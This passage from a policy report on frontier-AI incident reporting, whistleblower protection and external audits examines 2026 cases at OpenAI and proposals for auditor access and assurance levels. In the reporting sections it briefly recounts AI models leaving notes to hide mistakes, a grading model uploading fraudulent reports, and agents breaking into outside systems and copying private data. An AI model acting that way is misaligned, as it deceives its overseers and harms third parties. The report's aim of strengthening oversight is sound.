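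Some published cases fit the wording of the fourth part better. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model left notes telling later copies of itself to hide mistakes and be open "only if asked". In October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. Both look like deception of the developer outside a test for deception. It is much less clear that either shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a lab that wants to avoid reporting such a case can argue that it doesn't.

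The Medicare break-in and the wiki edits probably fall outside California's law. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI has not reported that the agents deceived it in either case. So the law most likely did not require OpenAI to tell California about an incident that led the Australian government to set up a taskforce.

The European code covers more incidents, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody. Under the code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face break-in, counting from 20 July. But the AI Act covers models placed on the European market, and the model that led the attack was only for internal research. OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, also copied private data from Hugging Face. The Next Web argued that the wiki incident fits none of the code's categories, because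 a dormant site full of agents' messages is neither a breach nor a serious harm. So OpenAI was right that no clear standard covered the case.

New York's law was not in force. Its definitions closely follow California's, so it would probably have missed the same incidents, but its deadline for the Hugging Face incident would have been about 23 July.

Enforcement has been slow. According to The Next Web, California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and 15 states had demanded that evidence about it be kept. Such an investigation could rest on ordinary laws about hacking or consumer protection as well as on SB 53.

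An investigator might do better to ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework than whether the incident met the definition. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its framework even if no incident was reportable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate parts on detecting critical safety incidents, investigating them and reporting them to outsiders. If OpenAI promised there that staff would pass on warnings like those of late May, and nobody did, that could be a violation.

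Federal law may change some of this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals before Congress in early December, none of which had become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to cases like Medicare because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An evaluator inside OpenAI in August might have seen the record of the break-in a month before Australia did.

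### What a good incident report contains

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes from the experience of other industries that reporting incidents can help others avoid the same mistake and can hold the organisation responsible for it. A report can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly. For example, an excellent technical explanation of why a model misbehaved may leave out who ignored the first warning.

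| Part of the report | What a good one contains | Sign of a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Separate dates for the event, the first warning, the moment staff understood it and each notice to outsiders | A single date of "discovery" |
| Scale | Counts, and the total they come from | "Many times" or "in rare cases", with no figure |
| People affected | Who they were and when the lab told them | An unnamed organisation, with no word on whether it knows |
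| Conditions | Which model it was, what the lab had asked it to do and which safeguards were off | A description of the safeguards on the public version |
| Cause | Why the model did it and why nobody stopped it | An explanation that covers only the model |
| Repairs | Each change, when it took effect and how the lab tested it | A promise to strengthen controls |
| Gaps | What the lab left out and why, and what it still doesn't know | "No evidence of harm", without saying which records the lab searched |

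The last row matters most when a lab has only partial records. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials. This is reassuring if OpenAI had a complete log of the agent's actions, but much less so if the log was incomplete. The agency could check the claim against its own server logs, which is another reason for a lab to tell a victim early, before the victim deletes those logs.

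OpenAI reported 27 cases of one model writing itself notes about not being subservient to humans, but said only that notes about hiding mistakes had appeared "many" times. Without a count, readers can't tell whether the second behaviour, which is arguably more dangerous, occurred 30 times or 30,000.

A lab's decision not to name a victim is harder to judge. In one of the two critical cases from October, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not identify. Naming the site could invite attacks if the flaw was still there. But OpenAI could have said that it had told the agency, and on what date, without helping an attacker.

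OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face does fairly well by these standards. It includes the warning signs of late May, which make the company look worse and which outsiders might never have found. It also gives figures that support its explanation that agents misbehave more when they keep working on something they cannot do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

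The report left out how many agents took part, which would look bad if OpenAI had not given METR the data to count them. METR published its count on the same day, and OpenAI confirmed it. The report also left out the exact instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, which is harder to defend. Forlini asked the company about this and got no reply. Readers cannot judge how far the agents went beyond what OpenAI had asked for without seeing the instructions, and it is hard to see how publishing them would help an attacker.

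## Letting staff raise concerns without spreading dangerous details

Outsiders could work out when OpenAI's 2026 accidents happened because the victims and some independent researchers had their own records. But many failures leave no trace outside the lab. If a lab drops a bad result from a system card, or runs a model with its monitoring switched off, usually only its staff can notice.

Whether anyone speaks up depends on how many employees know and how safe they feel. Suppose ten employees know that their lab is hiding a problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If a colleague's dismissal frightens them and each person's chance falls to 4%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 34%. If need-to-know rules also mean that only three people know, it falls to about 12%. These figures are rough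 because colleagues influence each other, but one dismissal can make all of them less likely to report.

The unilateralist's curse also applies within a single company, which is why labs need confidentiality rules. Employees may know about unpatched flaws, ways around safeguards and customers' private conversations. If each of 1,000 employees had a 0.1% chance per year of wrongly deciding to publish something dangerous, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 63%.

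A lab can often let staff report concealment while keeping dangerous knowledge secret, because the two tend to involve different information. An employee can show that managers ignored a warning by giving dates, names and decisions, without describing the method an attacker would need.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

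Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. The signature doesn't prove he had read them, since chief executives sign many long documents, but somebody at OpenAI had written the threat and others had used it. Within days the company dropped the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises.

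These terms are harder to defend than ordinary confidentiality. A non-disclosure agreement protects particular information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, including true criticism based on public facts. Confidentiality rules already covered any dangerous information a former employee had, so the ban on criticism mainly protected OpenAI's image. Because people could not mention the agreement, outsiders might have mistaken their silence for approval. OpenAI says it never took anyone's equity, but that is only a partial defence, because the threat alone can keep people quiet.

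### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

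1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away earned equity.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns publicly as well, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

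The fourth principle is the hardest for a lab to accept, because it lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed. The signers limited it somewhat by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. They also wrote that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline, but it did not adopt the four principles. Google declined to comment. The letter also concerned Anthropic, which acknowledged in July that it had used non-disparagement terms in some exit agreements. It said it was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

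Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers accused the company of recklessness but gave few details. The objection is fair, since readers could not check the accusation. But people who say a contract stops them from giving details can hardly give them without breaking it. An independent recipient, as in the second principle, could have examined the details without publishing them.

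Exit agreements were only part of the problem. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He had already left OpenAI when he said this, but his complaint is consistent with later reports about the company's economists.

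### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could monitor. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes and had helped write the 2020 report that recommended studying third-party audits.

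In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and breaking the trust their work required, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

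On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also denied leaking the information behind a September article in The Information about a new model that was harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their own work. Another rumour was that they had shared a board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

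The table compares the reasons the three say they heard with their replies. It also lists the records that would help settle each dispute.

| Employee | Reason the employee reports hearing | Employee's reply | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation | His messages to METR, and any written rules that already applied |
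| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no company secrets, removed sensitive details first, and kept his managers informed | The documents he shared, and his messages to managers and directors |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Email logs and her request to IT |

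OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused all three of breaking its policies more than once. In an internal memo, a research leader whom NPR does not name "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, and the company said it was still committed to outside evaluators.

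It is not entirely clear whether OpenAI's case for the dismissals includes the three employees' work with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company gave Fortune no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

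There are reasons to take OpenAI's account seriously. Employers often avoid publishing accusations against former staff for privacy and legal reasons. An employee who works with an auditor isn't entitled to send it everything. The letter also does not claim that OpenAI punished any of the 394 employees who had signed a petition in support of slowing AI development.

But privacy cannot explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the accused. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason only orally, without specifying what he had said to METR or when. If that is right, he had no real chance to answer the charge. The letter describes policies "being developed in real time," which conflicts with OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear. A dated copy of the rules would show which side is right, and OpenAI could probably publish it without revealing secrets.

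Koch and his co-authors point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Less than three weeks earlier, Altman had praised the idea of giving evaluators "employee-like access". The timing is weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI made so many safety announcements that autumn that almost any dismissal would have come soon after one.

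Earlier dismissals make the researchers' fears easier to understand. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive, an account thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Each case has an innocent explanation that outsiders can't easily confirm or rule out.

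The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI fired the three for raising concerns, or that they broke a clear rule. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same two positions. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Labs also largely decide what the public learns about staff dismissals.

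If the three did nothing unusual, their former colleagues have reason to be afraid. Even if the three did break a rule, colleagues who don't know which one may stop talking to auditors altogether.

### What the law protects

California and the European Union protect some AI employees who report problems. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would add federal protection in the United States. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to broaden the proposals it was considering.

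| | California, SB 53 | EU, Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Proposed |
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
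| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act or of certain other EU laws | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let foreigners take the technology |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or public authorities, and in some cases the public | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager or investigator inside the company |

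California's law goes further than ordinary whistleblower law by letting an employee report a danger that breaks no rule, but the danger must meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The law also leaves out many people who might notice concealment, such as a contractor or an engineer with no responsibility for safety. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, but it would not cover a danger that is legal.

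If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. A vague claim of broken trust would probably not meet that standard.

EU law covers more people and lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. However, the report must concern a breach of law. Courts in member states apply the rules, so a researcher employed in San Francisco might struggle to use them.

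Employees who talk to an outside auditor have little legal protection. Neither California's SB 53 nor the federal bill lists auditors among the people an employee can tell, and the EU rules would protect such a disclosure only in the limited cases where an employee may go public. METR is a private organisation, so SB 53 probably didn't protect Korbak's messages to it, however carefully he wrote them. Balesni might have a better claim if he had warned managers about a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal.

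### A procedure that a lab could adopt

Even without better laws, a lab can tell employees in advance whom they may contact and what they may say, starting with **a named list of outside recipients**. The list should include the relevant regulators, the lab's auditors, a lawyer of the employee's choice and at least one independent expert whom the lab does not pay. Employees should be able to contact anyone on it about a safety concern without asking permission. The list fails if everyone on it is friendly to the company, or if any recipient cannot store what it receives securely. It must also leave employees free to use any other channel the law protects.

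Labs also need **rules for removing dangerous detail** from staff reports. Suppose an engineer learns that the lab ran tests for a month without monitoring because the monitor had a known flaw. The engineer's report can give the dates, the model, the people who knew and the decision to continue, but it should leave out how to exploit the flaw. Someone else who knows the subject but did not work on the project should check the report within two working days.

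That reviewer could also remove the embarrassing parts, or never reply. If the deadline passes, the employee should be free to send the report with the method removed, and the lab should keep the full version for a regulator. A hash of the full version, made on the day the employee wrote it, would reveal any later change. Even a careful reviewer may miss that several harmless facts together give away a method, so the first copy should go to one recipient on the list instead of to the press.

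Staff who deal with auditors need written authorisation before the first conversation. One page is enough if it names the auditor, the subjects and kinds of document the employee may share, and a person who will answer questions about unclear cases within a day. With such a page, either Korbak or OpenAI could have shown whether a message was within his job.

A lab's authorisation for staff to talk to an auditor can be so narrow that the auditor learns only what the lab wants, or so vague that managers can reinterpret it later. The auditor should get a copy of the authorisation so that it can object to any restrictions. If the rules change during an investigation, the new version should be dated and should not apply to earlier conversations.

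Employees also need **a channel to the board** that bypasses the managers they are complaining about. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and every quarter it must inform its officers and directors of the reports, except those accused in them. A lab can open the same channel to all its staff and contractors.

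Anonymity offers little protection when only three people knew about the problem. The directors who receive a complaint may also be too close to the chief executive, or too weak to act. According to Fortune, three members of OpenAI's board who focused on AGI safety lost their seats after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. A regulator should therefore receive the complaint too if the directors have not answered it within a month.

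The last step is **outside review of dismissals**. Before a lab fires anyone who has raised a safety concern or worked with an auditor in the past year, an independent lawyer should examine the evidence and hear the employee's reply. In the meantime, the lab can keep paying the employee but cut off their access, which protects its secrets if the accusation against them is true. The lawyer should then publish a short finding on whether the evidence supports the lab's stated reason and whether the lab has treated others the same way for similar conduct.

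The comparison with other staff matters because most employees eventually break some information rule. A lab that wants to remove a critic may only need to find a violation that it would have overlooked in anyone else. A reviewer who sees only the critic's file would correctly conclude that a violation took place, so the reviewer also needs the records of similar cases. Someone other than management should choose the reviewer. A lab could still push a person out by taking away their work or leaving them out of meetings, so employees should be able to ask for a review before they are fired. Some may raise a weak concern just to gain protection, but that would only delay a dismissal by a few weeks while a lawyer reads the file.

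## Setting up an external audit

Unlike a complaints procedure, an external audit doesn't depend on an employee noticing a problem and deciding to report it. The auditor can read material that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish, and then tell the public whether the lab's claims are true.

### From checkable claims to full audits

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report that recommended a task force on audits, started from the problem that outsiders could not tell whether a lab was keeping its promise to be careful. The report called for labs to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough to be supported or contradicted by evidence. For example, a lab could say "we tested this model for two weeks before release" rather than "we take safety seriously". The report suggested sources of evidence including logs of what AI systems did, secure hardware and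 rewards for people who find flaws.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, describes how audits could work. At the time, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer could buy. Labs and evaluators negotiated confidential contracts, and some labs did not name the evaluators they had used.

The paper argues mainly from incentives. Managers who want to release a model on time may press the lab's safety team to test less or approve the model early. An outside auditor has no release date to meet and is less likely to share the team's assumptions. Auditors who work with several labs can also spot problems that the labs have in common. Customers and insurers benefit too, since few of them could evaluate a frontier model themselves.

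Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones. Dividing the work this way would also stop any single institution from controlling all oversight of AI. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal.

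### Four levels of assurance

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, so an audit at a high level could still find that a lab is unsafe. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | The answers and written reasoning of several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells it |
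| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also some of the model's internal calculations, samples of logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and staff from across the company | That the company is not actively deceiving it, and that the samples are typical |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Also the weights, and any system or decision it asks about | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
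| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs and the hardware itself, with surprise inspections | Very little about the company, but that the hardware's makers and the encryption are sound |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests. It might report, for example, that it tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But it would not know whether staff follow the policies it has seen, or whether the company has a more dangerous model elsewhere.

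An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting. Suppose a company ran 200 safety tests and misreported ten. An auditor who repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, has about a 66% chance of catching at least one. If the company misreported only two, the chance falls to 19%. If the company chooses the 20 tests, it can make sure the auditor catches none.

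At AAL-3, the auditor watches training runs and releases as they happen, and checks what the company's computers were used for. A large secret training run would show up as computer time the company can't account for. To hide one, the company would probably have to tamper with the monitoring.

AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect its data centres without warning, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level.

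They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought audits could already reach AAL-1, would be able to reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year, and might be able to reach the two highest levels in 2027 with heavy investment. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor cannot rule out that the lab is lying.

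### What to audit, and against what standard

If a lab claims that it monitors all the AI agents working inside the company, an auditor can't check this by testing the lab's newest public model, because the claim is about the company's practices.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one part of it can mislead. A lab might submit its best-behaved model while its engineers use another with wider permissions, or loosen a safety filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software lets it take hundreds of actions in a row. A lab can also protect its public service well but leave its model weights easy to steal.

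OpenAI's accidents in 2026 support the wider scope. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for scheming (secretly working against their developers) and is becoming an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with almost as much access as an employee. It therefore gains if labs accept its argument, but the dates of the incident support that argument.

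The auditor also needs a standard, which can come from the law, industry practice or the lab's own policies. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has yet written detailed criteria that everyone accepts. Laws such as California's SB 53 mostly require a lab to have a policy and follow it, so a lab that promises very little can pass an audit that checks only those requirements.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to prove or disprove a lab's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. In the monitoring example, the lab and the auditor could agree beforehand that the claim means monitoring at least 99% of the agents' working time, with staff reading serious alerts within an hour. If the lab would commit to only 50%, the public could see that too. The auditor should still be free to choose its methods and widen its inquiry,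 because it may not know at the start where the problems are.

### How much access the auditor needs

Stephen Casper and others argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model questions and read its answers. If one prompt in 10,000 makes a model do something dangerous, an auditor who sends 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it.

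With white-box access, which includes the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards the dangerous behaviour. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has abilities it normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues add that auditors should see how the lab built the model and what its own tests found. Another problem with relying on answers alone is that models can sometimes detect a test and may behave better than usual.

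The access an auditor needs depends on the claim it is checking. In the monitoring example, the auditor would need the company's computing records, not the weights, to compare the time agents spent working with the time the monitor covered. If agents worked for 50,000 hours in a month and the monitor recorded 46,000, it covered 92%, and the auditor would know which 4,000 hours to ask about.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

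### Guarding the lab's secrets and the auditor's

An auditor can protect a lab's secrets by working in its offices, on its computers and under a confidentiality agreement. The lab can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none of them sees all of it. Companies planning a merger already protect confidential information with "clean teams", whose members may read the other company's information but take no part in decisions where it would give an advantage.

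Technology may eventually do some of this work. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that runs an auditor's tests on a protected chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. So far they have tried it only with small models that no customer uses. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method that could let a lab prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else, but these proofs still need too much computing power to use on a large scale.

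The auditor also needs to protect its test questions. A lab that sees them could train its model to answer them, so the lab should agree not to keep the questions or train on them. The auditor can also hide unusual phrases in its tests and check later whether a new model has learned them.

### Who pays, how often, and who reads the report

The audited company usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say the fee must not depend on the result, but an auditor may still go easy on a client it hopes to keep. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors depend on a few large clients.

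Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. That limit would be hard to apply to AI. If an auditor worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and each paid the same, it would get about 17% of its income from each. The paper calls for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors. Every lab could pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire them. The cost should not be an obstacle, since even $5 million a year is 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

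How often to audit something depends on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining management and security once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major training run, a release or a serious incident. Settings that change daily would need automated monitoring. For example, a finding that a monitor covers all agents becomes false as soon as an engineer exempts a new kind of job. The audit report should therefore list the changes that would invalidate its conclusions.

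Different readers need different versions of the report. The table follows the paper's suggestions and applies them to the monitoring example.

| Reader | Version | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Directors, senior executives and some regulators | The full report | The 92% figure, the jobs the monitor missed and the ways an agent could avoid it |
| Other staff and relevant government bodies | A lightly redacted report | The figure and the missed jobs, but not the ways to avoid the monitor |
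| The public | A summary that the auditor confirms is fair | The promised 99%, the actual 92%, the level of assurance and whether the lab has fixed the gap |

### The offers of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as an employee. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

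On 18 September a coalition of evaluators that includes METR replied with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and helped develop the methods behind modern AI. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent of the labs, with full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings.
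2. Each lab should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree.
3. Evaluators must be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Labs must not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
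5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data needs protection.

The condition on publication is probably the hardest for labs to accept. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

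The White House accord is voluntary and much less demanding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

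The companies' audit agreement had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. By the end of January, each should have minimum standards for its technical safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire a firm on 31 December and still have no audit a year later.

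Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), a METR team has begun receiving employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord. But the agreements do not give the assessors the employee-level access that Altman promised on 12 September, and OpenAI did not mention that promise in its announcement. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

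### Leaks, shortages and false assurance

A lab may reasonably worry that an auditor will pass its secrets to a rival, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that auditors can spread good safety practices between labs, but a training secret could spread the same way. Clean teams and confidentiality agreements reduce the risk, and they work well enough that banks and arms makers admit auditors. It would also help if each contract listed the kinds of safety technique an auditor may share with other labs.

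The shortage of auditors is harder to fix quickly. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares. They also suggest training university researchers and protecting careful auditors from lawsuits by companies that dislike the results. These measures won't produce many new auditors before the accord's deadline, so some companies may hire firms that know little about AI.

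A poor audit may be worse than none if people trust it too much. Suppose 20% of labs have a serious problem, and an auditor never reports a problem that does not exist. If a quick audit finds 30% of serious problems, a clean report should lower the chance that a lab has one to about 15%. If a thorough audit finds 90%, a clean report should lower it to about 2%. A lab that passes the quick audit has an incentive to let customers think it passed the thorough one. This is the best reason to print the level of assurance on every report, although many readers will look only at the verdict.

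AI companies generally accept outside assessment but want a say in its terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published a report on good practice in third-party assessments. The report presents these assessments as a supplement to the labs' own work. Brundage and colleagues welcome the group's efforts. Auditors should consider the labs' advice on method, because labs know their own systems best, but the companies being audited should not have the final say.

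### Whether there is anything to audit yet

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks talk of auditing is premature, at least for the risk that humans lose control of AI, because labs' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute and nobody has a settled way to measure it. A model that scores well on a test of good behaviour may have learned only to pass the test.

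Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate like scientists and publish as much evidence as they can. Labs could then copy each other's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to discuss in private. Independent scientists, who would gain less than lab employees from moving fast, could help write the eventual standards. Readers could also tell whether an evaluator had been careful or too lenient with a lab. She acknowledges that this openness has limits. For example, METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include the instructions it gave to the AI models it used.

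Her objection is strong when the audit covers the claim that a lab's models pose little risk. An auditor who endorsed that claim would be giving an opinion, and the public would need the evidence to judge it. But many of the disputes in 2026 were about plain facts that an auditor could settle without new science, such as whether a monitor was running or when staff learned of a break-in.

The two approaches can conflict when a lab offers more access in return for less publication. Outsiders who suspect that the lab is hiding something should prefer an auditor with full access, even if it can publish only a page. An investigator who sees less but can publish the evidence is a better choice for outsiders who want to know how dangerous the models are.

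## Judging whether an external audit was independent

When an auditor can't publish all the evidence it saw, readers have to take part of its account on trust. How much they should trust it depends partly on who chose and paid the auditor, who decided what it would examine and for how long, and what the company let it see. It also matters who could cut text from the report, whether the cuts are visible, and whether the company could have withdrawn from the audit without anyone knowing.

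Four audits from 2026 had quite different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without human permission. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. On 20 October METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment, and in November it reviewed another section. The fourth involved Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

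| | Four companies, May | OpenAI and Hugging Face, August | Anthropic's risk report, October and November | Faculty at Anthropic, from September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
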